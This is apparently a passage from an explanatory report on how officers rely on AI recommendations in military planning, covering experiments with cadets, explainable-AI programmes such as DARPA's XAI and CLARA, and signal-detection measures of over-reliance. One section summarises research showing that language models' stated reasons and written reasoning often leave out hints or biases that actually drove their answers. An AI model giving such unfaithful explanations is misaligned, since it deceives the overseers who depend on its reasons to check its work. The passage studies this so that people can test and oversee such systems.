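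People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. People also switched to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, in which they had less time or saw less of the aircraft. So people don't always reject advice they can't check, and those with no firm answer of their own may accept it because they can't check it.

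Horowitz and Kahn defend studying members of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this job and that nothing suggests they would do it differently from the public. That argument is harder to accept for officers in a headquarters, who have years of training, answer to a commander and may have to live with the result. Choosing a course of action is also much less like matching shapes than the job in the study. The researchers call for studies of military people and other military tasks.

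### Experiments with cadets and officers

Several such studies have since appeared. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft task at West Point in May 2025, and Dobos and colleagues tested officer cadets in Australia. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, reports two experiments with Israeli personnel. Lushenko surveyed senior American officers in October 2023.

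| Study | People | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets, compared with 702 members of the public | Identify an aircraft, then keep or change the answer after advice | When AI advice was wrong, about 8% of cadets' answers followed it, against 18% of the public's |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian officer cadets | Decide whether to shoot in 12 video clips with correct, incorrect or no AI labels | No detectable effect of the labels |
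| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Judge advice from a replica of a real targeting system | Aversion to the AI's advice, especially when many civilians might die |
| Lushenko | Officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges | Rate their trust in AI systems described on paper | The highest precision raised trust by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

The West Point result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. The gap in over-reliance remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit.

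The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but in only 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets. The cadets' responses are what trust calibration should look like, though they were based on a one-line description and not on a record of the adviser's performance.

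Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of cases, about the same as the public's 45 percent, but the cadet figure may count as rejections cases where a cadet kept a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the cadet's first answer. However, 236 cadets each did five easy rounds, and the AI gave advice in four rounds out of nine, which makes about 524 easy rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet. Those rounds could account for most of the 44 percent.

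In the Australian experiment, the cadets controlled a simulated remote weapon and watched clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops. They had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips, the researchers added boxes and labels like those of real object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no difference. Dobos and colleagues suggest this was because the cadets were confident in what they could see for themselves.

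With 81 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the three kinds of clip were equally common, each accounted for about 324 decisions. If cadets were also right about 80 percent of the time, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was close to nine percentage points or larger. It would probably have missed a label that misled one cadet in twenty, which would matter a great deal in combat.

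*Black Box Warfare* has by far the largest military sample, and it found aversion to the AI's advice, contrary to the fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine suggests. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), also reports that explanatory features reduced the aversion. According to a reader's summary on the same site, both experiments compared advice from an AI with advice from human analysts. Preferring the analyst is under-reliance only if the AI's advice was sound. Even with a good system, extra reluctance could be right when a strike might kill many civilians.

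These results also fit poorly with early press reports that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to approve targets from a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. But the results and the reports could both be accurate, even for the same people. A volunteer who knows that researchers are watching and has no queue of targets waiting has more time and more reason to be careful than an operator whose superiors have already decided how much error to tolerate.

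Lushenko measured trust, which is less direct evidence of how officers would behave. His officers rated imaginary systems that varied in nine respects, including purpose, precision and casualties. Average trust rose from 0.59 for moderate precision to 0.70 for the highest. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when it left people some control. But they knew each system's precision and results before rating it, whereas an officer choosing from a ranked list knows neither for the plan she picks.

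Much of the disagreement among the studies arises from differences in how much people could judge for themselves. The Australian cadets could see whether a stranger was carrying a rifle, so they had little need of a label. An officer at a desk can't see whether the northern road will be open at 04:00, and she won't know whether she chose well until the patients arrive. Her position is closer to that of people in the hard rounds of the aircraft experiment, who saw less and followed the machine more.

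## Explaining a recommendation so that an officer can check it

An officer who can't see the northern road needs another way to judge a plan that uses it, and the usual proposal is to have the software explain its recommendation. Explainable AI refers to methods that show a person why a system gave a particular output. In a headquarters, an explanation should help the officer tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one in the time she has, rather than just persuade her to accept both more readily.

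The officer doesn't need to see all of the system's reasoning to check its recommendation. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, note that people delegate complicated reasoning to software to be spared it, so making them follow every step would defeat the purpose. A supervisor mainly needs to know whether the system can do the task within her intent. In the evacuation, she can ignore most of the software's route search, but she needs to know whether its map still shows the fallen bridge as usable.

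### What each kind reveals and what it costs to check

No single kind of explanation answers all the questions that a user might ask an AI system. Gunning's 2017 DARPA briefing, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists several of these questions, including "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

| Kind of explanation | Example from the evacuation | What it reveals | What checking it takes |
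|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions and data | A patrol reported the northern road open at 21:40 | What the plan depends on | Perhaps one call per assumption; the list may be long and still leave something out |
| Why B and not A | B is four points less punctual and 30 points more robust | The trade-off behind the order | Seconds for the arithmetic, longer to find out where the scores came from |
| What would change the ranking | A leads if B's robustness is below 0.67 | How fragile the order is | Comparing one threshold with what the officer knows |
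| Confidence | On time in 78% of runs | How often the plan worked in the model | A record of past forecasts and results, which she may not have |
| Simulation playback | The convoy moves across a map | The events behind the score | Minutes per run, and one run may be untypical |
| Rules or proofs | A convoy needs an open road; the northern road is open; so B is allowed | Each step from the data to the conclusion | Software can check the steps; people have to check the data |
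| A language model's written rationale | A paragraph recommending B | What the model produced when asked for reasons | Checking each claim against some other source |

An officer can use the contrast with A quickly. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, B loses 0.024 to A on punctuality and 0.010 on free assets but gains 0.060 on robustness, which puts it 0.026 ahead. B's whole lead comes from the robustness score, which is the staff's opinion, so the officer knows to question the staff about that score.

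The explanation can also give the thresholds at which the ranking would change. A would overtake B if B's robustness fell below 0.67, or if its on-time rate fell below about 74 percent. These figures stay useful after she has chosen, because a later report that puts B below either threshold is a reason to reopen the decision. Changing the weights can also reverse the order, but the weights express what the commander wants, so checking with a patrol can't settle them.

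Confidence figures are easy to misread. The 78 percent is the share of simulated runs in which the patients arrived on time, not the chance that they will. A plain statement that nobody has reported on the road since 21:40 is less precise but more useful, because it shows her something she can check.

Playback suits officers who judge a plan by imagining it unfold, as the fire commanders did. The developers of the US Army's course-of-action recommender relied on it to address the problem of trust. According to C4ISRNET, users can pause the recording or speed it up, watch how units move and fight, and then decide whether they trust the simulation in that instance. But a randomly chosen run of option B will show the patients arriving on time nearly four times out of five, so an officer learns more from watching a few of the late runs. The developers also planned to highlight critical points,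 such as a place that vehicles must reach by a set time or the moment a unit starts to run out of fuel, which would spare her from watching hours of uneventful driving.

*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes an experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami that compared four kinds of explanation: why a system had done something, why it had not done something else, what it would do if an event occurred, and how to get it to do something. Explaining why the system had acted most improved people's understanding, trust and acceptance of what it did. But a designer who chooses an explanation because it raises acceptance may be choosing the most persuasive one.

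### A bad and a good explanation of option B

Suppose the software ranks B first and displays this:

> Option B best balances speed, safety and efficient use of resources. 400 simulations and a comprehensive risk assessment indicate that the northern road is the most resilient route and fully supports the commander's intent. Confidence in this recommendation is high.

The explanation reads well but is no use to the officer, because the number of simulations is the only fact in it that she could check before the convoy leaves. With "northern" changed to "direct", it would make an equally good case for option A. It also leaves out that option B was the least punctual of the three.

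A better version might read:

> B, the northern road, ranks first by a margin too small for the simulation to confirm. It was on time in 312 of 400 runs, against 328 for A and 360 for C, but C would tie up nearly all the aircraft. B leads A because the staff rated B 0.80 for robustness and A 0.50. If B's true figure is below 0.67, A leads. The first thing to check is whether the road is still open, because a patrol reported it open at 21:40 and there is no later report. In 61 of B's 88 late runs, the convoy met a flooded ford. The simulation did not include loading stretchers in the dark.

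Most people can read that in about half a minute, so an officer with two minutes for the plan has about 90 seconds left to call someone who knows the state of the ford. If the ford has flooded, she can drop B without redoing any of the analysis.

The "check first" line is the hardest to get right. The software has to choose an assumption that would change the decision if it were false and that somebody can verify in time. A line about fuel consumption might be equally true but waste the officer's only call. The explanation also can't list an assumption that neither the staff nor the software has identified, so a bad plan can still come with a good explanation.

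### DARPA's XAI programme

DARPA's research on explanations of this sort ran from 2017 to 2021, under a programme formulated in 2015, according to the programme's own retrospective, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). The programme aimed to help the people who use AI systems understand, trust and manage them. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write of systems that users can "appropriately" trust, which leaves room for an explanation that lowers trust. They divide the work into building machine-learning models that are easier to explain, designing interfaces to present the explanations, and studying the psychology of effective explanations.

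When the teams tested their explanations on people, users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only announced them. Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could cancel the benefit. Explanations helped most in unusual cases and when the AI was wrong.

That last finding is awkward for a headquarters because an officer doesn't know in advance which recommendations are wrong, so she has to read the explanations of the sound ones too. The preference for explained decisions is weak support for any particular design, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. The programme's test problems also mostly concerned data classification and the behaviour of autonomous systems, not the choice between military plans.

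### A first and a second plan for unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports an experiment that used something closer to a ranked list. Participants used a computer to direct several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, a software agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice, and the participant had to choose between them.

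The researchers varied how much the agent's display revealed, using a scheme with three levels:

- The basic display showed the plan, such as which vehicle would search which sector.
- The middle level added the agent's reasoning. It listed factors such as speed and sensor coverage, and drew them as a wheel whose wedges differed in size.
- The highest level added projected outcomes and what the agent was unsure of, with lines such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

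Each participant worked through eight missions at each of the three levels. In three of every eight, Plan A was wrong because of information outside the agent's reasoning, such as the commander's intent or a new intelligence report. Participants received this information in messages before they chose. Their position was much like that of an officer with an unread patrol report.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, gives the rates at the two higher levels and each level's gain over the one below. Subtracting those gains gives approximate rates for the basic display. The last column is calculated from the five missions in which A was right and the three in which it was wrong.

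| Display | Accepted A when it was right | Rejected A when it was wrong | Right choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | About 76% | About 55% | About 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | About 80% |
| Plan, reasoning, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | About 86% |

Accepting plan A every time would have been right in 62.5 percent of missions, so people with the basic display added little. Showing the reasoning helped them with both sound and unsound plans. The highest level cut their acceptance of unsound plans from 33 to 19 percent and barely changed their acceptance of sound ones, as an explanation should. Mercado and colleagues also found no increase in workload or response time.

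The same gains may not appear in a headquarters. Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* that the participants were college students. The agent was also wrong three times in eight, which gave them plenty of reason to stay alert. If officers behaved the same way with a tool that is right 97 percent of the time, then out of every 100 plans they would reject about 11 sound ones to catch two or three bad ones. As they gained experience with the tool, they would probably reject fewer of both.

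According to Bhaskara, the agent's recommendations in the experiment were sometimes wrong, but the information supporting them was always accurate. No headquarters can guarantee such accuracy, whereas participants never had to wonder whether an explanation was false.

### When more explanation doesn't help

Chen and colleagues describe a later near-replication by Stowers and colleagues, which added projections and uncertainty in separate steps. People again performed best with the fullest display, but this time they took longer to respond. Bhaskara adds that they rated the same display lowest for usability, and that Stowers and colleagues had not reported the statistics needed to judge either result. In another experiment, on a robot that carried supplies for a squad, predictions helped people understand what the robot would do, but information about uncertainty did not help them further.

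Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while doing plenty of other work, and software suggested changes of route. One group saw only the suggestions. A second also saw the reason for each one, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the reason and how old the report behind it was, for instance one hour.

People given only the reason were less likely to accept bad suggestions than people given no reason. Those who were also told the age of the report behaved much like the group given no reason. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra detail was ambiguous, since fog reported an hour ago might have thickened or gone. The group that saw only the reason performed best but reported the least trust.

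The good explanation of option B also includes the time of a report, along with what the officer should do about it. This may avoid the problem, but nobody should assume so without testing the explanation on officers.

In a second experiment, participants could see information about both routes. The software's reasons then helped little, and seemed to worsen performance among people who described themselves as prone to complacency. A reason may be less useful to an officer who already has good information about the roads than to one who has just come on shift.

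Chan describes a surveillance study by Rovira and colleagues in which showing people the context behind a recommendation improved their performance only when they were under heavy demand. In a study by Helldin, seeing the system's reasoning helped people identify targets more accurately, but they took longer and found the work harder. That display contained far more information than the others, so either the reasoning or the amount of information could have slowed them down.

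The best-known evidence that explanations may not help comes from outside the military. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were favourable and answer questions from a law-school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but explaining it didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

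This seems to contradict Mercado and colleagues, whose participants accepted more good plans and fewer bad ones. The reason may be that the students choosing plans had other information to compare the explanation with. They had messages about the commander's intent, so they could notice that the agent had left it out. Someone looking at highlighted words in a review has only the review. The highlighting shows what the software relied on, but the reader still has to interpret the whole text to know whether the software got it right. If officers formed a judgement before seeing the advice, they would have something to compare it with, though that changes the procedure and not the explanation.

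### Making checking cheaper than redoing the work

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the advice, and that most explanations don't allow this. For example, finding the way out of a maze can take a long time, but once somebody draws the route, anyone can check whether it crosses a wall.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In easy mazes, explanations didn't make people less likely to accept wrong answers, because solving the maze took about as long as checking the explanation. In hard mazes, explanations did help if they were easy to follow. People also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer paid more. These results fit the view that people check advice when the benefit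 exceeds the effort.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues would have predicted. People relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources make an answer easier to check, so the finding about sources supports Fok and Weld. If planning software uses a second model to polish the wording of an explanation, it may remove a contradiction that would have alerted the officer.

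The Israeli experiments published in 2026 are a weaker test. Acceptance was higher with explanatory features, but that could be because people had checked the advice or because they found it more convincing.

Parts of a military plan are quicker to check than to produce. The officer might need 90 minutes to draw up another evacuation plan, but she can confirm that the ford is passable with one call. She can check fuel, distances and departure times against a list, and software can do most of that for her. These checks test whether a plan would work.

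Checking whether B is better than everything the software discarded takes her more work, because she would have to repeat the search. An explanation can show her why B beat A and C, but it won't include a fourth route that the simplified model scored badly. An accurate display would therefore describe B as workable and better than the listed alternatives, but not as the best plan. That is often enough for a commander who wants a workable plan.

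An officer also has to be able to check the recommendation in the time available. If each assumption takes two minutes to confirm, an officer with four minutes can confirm two, so the order in which the software lists the assumptions matters more than how many it includes.

### Reasons that a language model writes

A faithful explanation reports what determined the output. Software that ranks options with a formula can explain a ranking faithfully by printing the scores and weights. A language model that ranks the options itself has no such formula to print. When an officer asks for its reasons, it generates text that is likely to follow the request and the ranking, and nothing checks that text against the computation that produced the ranking. The reasons may be accurate, or they may just be the ones a staff officer would typically give for choosing a northern road.

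Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always labelled A. The models then favoured A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible arguments about the question. A planning prompt could cause the same bias if the first option wins in every sample problem.

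Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so the text can influence the result, but it can still leave out information the model used. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases in which the model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent. Developers have since replaced both models, so these rates are weak evidence about the one a headquarters might buy today. But the omissions were frequent enough that a buyer should ask for a test of the current model.

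In a headquarters, the hint could be a line in the order showing that the commander likes helicopters. If the model ranks option C first because of that line but its explanation cites speed instead, the officer will check the speed. She may find every statement true and still not know why C ranked first.

The staff can test whether a stated reason affects the ranking by changing the input. If the rationale says that B leads because a storm threatens the direct road, they can delete the storm from the problem and ask again. They can also change things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or a remark about the commander's preferences. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, they need to run each version repeatedly. Even if B comes first in all 20 runs without the storm, another option could still lead in up to about 14 percent of runs, at 95 percent confidence.

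If a system ranks option B first and cites a storm as a reason, removing the storm from the input may leave B first even though the storm affected the ranking, because a second good reason can be enough to keep it there. Removing the stated reasons one at a time and then together helps to show whether the storm counted. If the ranking changes when someone only reorders the options, the result is easier to interpret, because no acceptable reason could explain the change.

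In a safer design, a simulator and a published formula produce the scores, and the language model only puts them into sentences. Ordinary software can then compare each number in the text with the record and block any paragraph that doesn't match. The text could still mislead by emphasis, for instance by leaving B's 88 late runs for the last line. A fixed template avoids that but makes the prose duller.

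In COA-GPT's original design, one model wrote both the plan and the argument for it, so an officer should treat each overview as a list of claims to check.

### Proofs instead of prose: CLARA

In February 2026, DARPA began CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), a research programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists course-of-action planning among the programme's example applications.

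Machine learning can be applied to many kinds of problem but makes errors that are hard to explain, whereas automated reasoning can prove its answers but applies to fewer problems and can become too slow when the knowledge is complex. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) argues that the common practice of attaching reasoning components to a language model afterwards gives only limited assurance. CLARA's teams are to build the logic into the learning system instead.

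Grosof (2026), the programme's manager, defines assurance in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* as verifiability with strong explainability. Software should check each answer by constructing a proof that people who aren't experts in logic can follow. The proof would be hierarchical, so a reader could start with the conclusion and expand only the steps she doubts.

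For the evacuation, the top line might be that B is viable. Opening it would show that the vehicles have enough fuel and that the northern road is open. Opening the claim about the road would show the patrol's report of 21:40, so the officer could get from the conclusion to the doubtful fact in two steps.

Grosof also counts fine-grained editing as part of strong explainability. An officer could mark the ford as flooded, and the software would withdraw every conclusion that depended on the ford being passable. That would answer the 2017 briefing's question about correcting errors, something a written rationale can't do.

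DARPA requires teams to combine at least one kind of machine learning with at least one kind of automated reasoning in the first phase, and at least three kinds in total in the second. The results must be fully verifiable, with an error rate no higher than the best existing systems have. Computing time may grow no faster than a polynomial function of the amount of knowledge (its square or cube, for example), because exponential growth would soon make the method unusable.

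Grosof illustrates the problem with 600 statements, each of which may be true or false. Giving the probability of every combination takes 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, more than any computer could store. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440, are needed. As with SCEPTER's groups of units, this reduction depends on the groups being independent. If the software treats the convoy and the helicopters as independent when one storm can stop both, its proof may contain no errors and still give the wrong probability.

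Proofs have a more basic limit, since they only show that a conclusion follows from its premises. If the map shows the fallen bridge as standing, CLARA could prove that option A is viable. But unlike a fluent paragraph, the proof would list the standing bridge as a premise, so an officer who knows it has fallen could spot the error. If the premise came from a neural network's analysis of a satellite image, she would still need to ask how often the network is wrong about bridges.

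Grosof supports the case for rules with a banking pilot in which software checked compliance with a Federal Reserve regulation. He reports about 100 times fewer false alarms than the existing, essentially manual practice, and an audit trail for each result. But a bank regulation is already a set of written rules. Fuel limits and many of the rules on who may be attacked are also written down, whereas the amount of risk to the patients that a commander will accept isn't a written rule until she makes it one.

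CLARA offers up to $2 million per project, for a first phase of 15 months and an optional second phase of nine. DARPA (2026) set a target of 16 June for the awards and expected work to start on 22 June. On that timetable the first phase would end in September 2027, so an officer choosing software before then will have to check its recommendations using assumptions, thresholds and phone calls.

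## Measuring and correcting an officer's reliance on the system

A headquarters can measure whether an officer's checks catch bad plans. It gives her recommendations whose quality it already knows and counts which ones she accepts:

1. Build a test set of sound and unsound recommendations, in the format the software normally uses.
2. Have the officer work through them at a realistic pace, and record whether she accepts or rejects each one.
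3. Count the unsound plans she accepted (over-reliance) separately from the sound plans she rejected (under-reliance).
4. Choose a remedy that suits the error she makes.
5. Test her again on new plans of similar difficulty.

Most of the work goes into building the set of test plans. Competent planners often disagree about whether a plan would work, so the staff should keep only plans that several planners independently judged the same way. Each unsound plan also needs a fault that the officer could find with the information she has, such as a patrol report that contradicts the route, because otherwise accepting the plan wouldn't be over-reliance.

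These choices make the test easier than real work, where many plans are borderline. The set also needs far more bad plans than a good tool would produce, and people are more alert when errors are common. An officer will therefore probably do somewhat better in the test than on duty.

At two minutes each, 100 plans take three hours and 20 minutes. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes an experiment on a similar scale, in which people spent 2.5 hours on training, 120 trials with an automated adviser, and questionnaires. The researchers excluded three people who answered more than 5 percent of the trials in under a second. A headquarters could use the same rule to identify officers who were answering without considering the plans.

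### Why asking about trust isn't enough

A questionnaire is much quicker. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how well people use AI, describes a three-question trust scale that predicts whether people intend to rely on a system. But the review warns that a trust score, high or low, can't establish good judgement. An officer may be right to trust the software highly, but her score doesn't show which of its plans she would reject.

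Trust is also a weak predictor of behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and found a quite low average correlation across people. When experimenters made automation more reliable, people's trust ratings rose twice as fast as their use of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that self-reported reliance accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how far people followed an AI's advice. That figure may overstate the relationship, because the paper also reports negative correlations within individual test groups.

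Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they doubted AI's competence, yet relied on it heavily. The paper attributes this partly to social barriers to asking human experts. A junior officer who doesn't want to wake the logistics chief at 03:00 might likewise rely on software she distrusts.

Studies that record behaviour often measure only part of it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. The most common measure, used in 16, was the accuracy of the final decisions, which does not distinguish between the two errors.

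### Three officers and 100 recommendations

Suppose three officers each judge the same 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound and 20 unsound.

| Officer | Sound plans accepted | Unsound plans accepted | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 82 |
| Y | 50 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 66 |
| Z | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 88 |
| Accepting everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |

X scores only two points more than an officer who accepts every plan without reading it, although she looks much better than Y. She missed 16 of the 20 bad plans, while Y caught 16 of them but also rejected 30 good ones.

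Signal detection theory separates an officer's ability to tell good plans from bad ones from her general readiness to accept. It uses two rates: H, the share of sound plans she accepts, and F, the share of unsound plans she accepts. The function z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is 1.96. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

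c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of 0 means she can't tell sound plans from unsound ones, and a higher d′ means she tells them apart better. A negative c means she leans towards accepting plans, and a positive c towards rejecting them. For X, d′ is 1.96 − 0.84 = 1.12, and c is −(1.96 + 0.84) / 2 = −1.40.

| Officer | H | F | d′ | c | Total cost if accepting a bad plan costs 10 and rejecting a good one costs 1 |
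|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.975 | 0.80 | 1.12 | −1.40 | 162 |
| Y | 0.625 | 0.20 | 1.16 | +0.26 | 70 |
| Z | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 | 48 |

X and Y tell good plans from bad about equally well and differ almost entirely in how readily they accept a plan. Which of them does less harm depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In the evacuation, rejecting a good plan might waste ninety minutes, while accepting a bad one might strand 60 patients. If rejecting a good plan counts as 1 unit of harm and accepting a bad one as 10, X's errors do more than twice as much harm as Y's. Rejecting all 100 plans would do 80 units of harm, which is less than X's errors do, so the headquarters would do better to ignore the software than to let X use it. X does better than Y only if accepting a bad plan is less than about 2.3 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. The commander has to decide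 how much worse one error is than the other, because that is a judgement about risk.

Suppose the commander urges X to be more sceptical until her leaning matches Y's. If her d′ stays the same, she will accept about 49 sound plans and four unsound ones, almost the same as Y. Even with the best possible leaning, her cost would be about 65, well above Z's 48. Urging officers to put more or less trust in the software shifts c, but raising d′ takes better evidence or more skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats oversight as signal detection, examines whether overseers can detect the relevant cues at all. If nobody has reported that the ford is flooded, a more suspicious officer is no better at spotting the plans that depend on it.

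One test of this size measures leaning more precisely than discrimination, because it contains only 20 unsound plans. The gap in c between X and Y is 1.66, give or take about 0.55, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The gap in d′ between Z and X is 1.0, give or take about 1.1, so it could be luck, and a second test is needed to confirm Z's apparent skill.

The formula also fails when an officer accepts all or none of the plans of one kind, since z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of plans. But because the set contains more sound plans than unsound ones, an officer who accepts all 100 plans then gets a d′ of about 0.5, even though she has not distinguished between the two kinds. The staff should therefore always read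 d′ alongside the raw counts.

### Does the officer improve on the software?

Y gave fewer correct answers than the software would have given alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that this is common in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When the task was to choose from fixed options, as an officer does with a ranked list, they did 0.27 worse than the better of the two.

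People working with an AI beat both the AI alone and people alone when people were better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, the AI was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. They identified birds 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine. If so, officers will be worst at knowing when to overrule planning software on unfamiliar problems, where they need the software most.

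Later evidence first weakened the 2024 finding and then supported it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis showed no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) then analysed 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

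These averages don't justify removing the officer. They combine many kinds of task and measure, and few of the measures weight the two kinds of error separately. Y gets 14 points fewer correct responses than she would by accepting everything. But if accepting a wrong recommendation counts ten times as much as rejecting a correct one, her errors total 70, compared with 200 for accepting everything. Where law or policy requires a person to decide, it is also more useful to compare people using the AI with people working alone, and in that comparison the AI helps.

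The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though it can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. In the evacuation, the software could check fuel and timings while the officer compared the plan with the patrol reports and the commander's intent.

### Checking the system's own confidence

Some tools attach a confidence figure to each recommendation. The figure is calibrated if, of all the plans labelled 80 percent, about 80 percent turn out to be sound. The same 100 recommendations can test this:

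| Stated confidence | Plans | Sound plans | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 42 | 84% |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The tool is overconfident about the plans an officer is least likely to check, even though its average stated confidence, 83.5 percent, is close to the 80 percent of plans that are sound. If she reads only the plans labelled below 95 percent, she saves 100 minutes but lets through eight bad plans, when a 95 percent label implies two or three. The tool is underconfident in the lowest row, but with only 20 plans that could easily be chance.

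Calibration alone isn't enough. A tool that assigned 80 percent confidence to every plan would be perfectly calibrated if it was right 80 percent of the time, but it wouldn't help the officer choose which plans to check.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function makes people stop and think before accepting advice. For example, an officer might have to choose a course of action before seeing the ranking, or write down why the top option could be wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that, in one-off decisions, such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. It also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the versions that reduced over-reliance most were often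 the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

Recording an officer's first judgement also improves the measurement, because an officer who already favoured the northern road hasn't relied on the software when she accepts its recommendation to use that road. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that leave such cases out. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

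People who give their own answer before seeing the AI's may then refuse to change it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets, mostly on medical diagnosis, online reviews and misinformation. People switched to the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which means people were poor at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and tended to reject its advice.

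Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI each decide alone, and that a second person break the tie if they disagree. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. The method needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, so if each judgement takes two minutes, it adds an average of about half a minute to a minute per decision.

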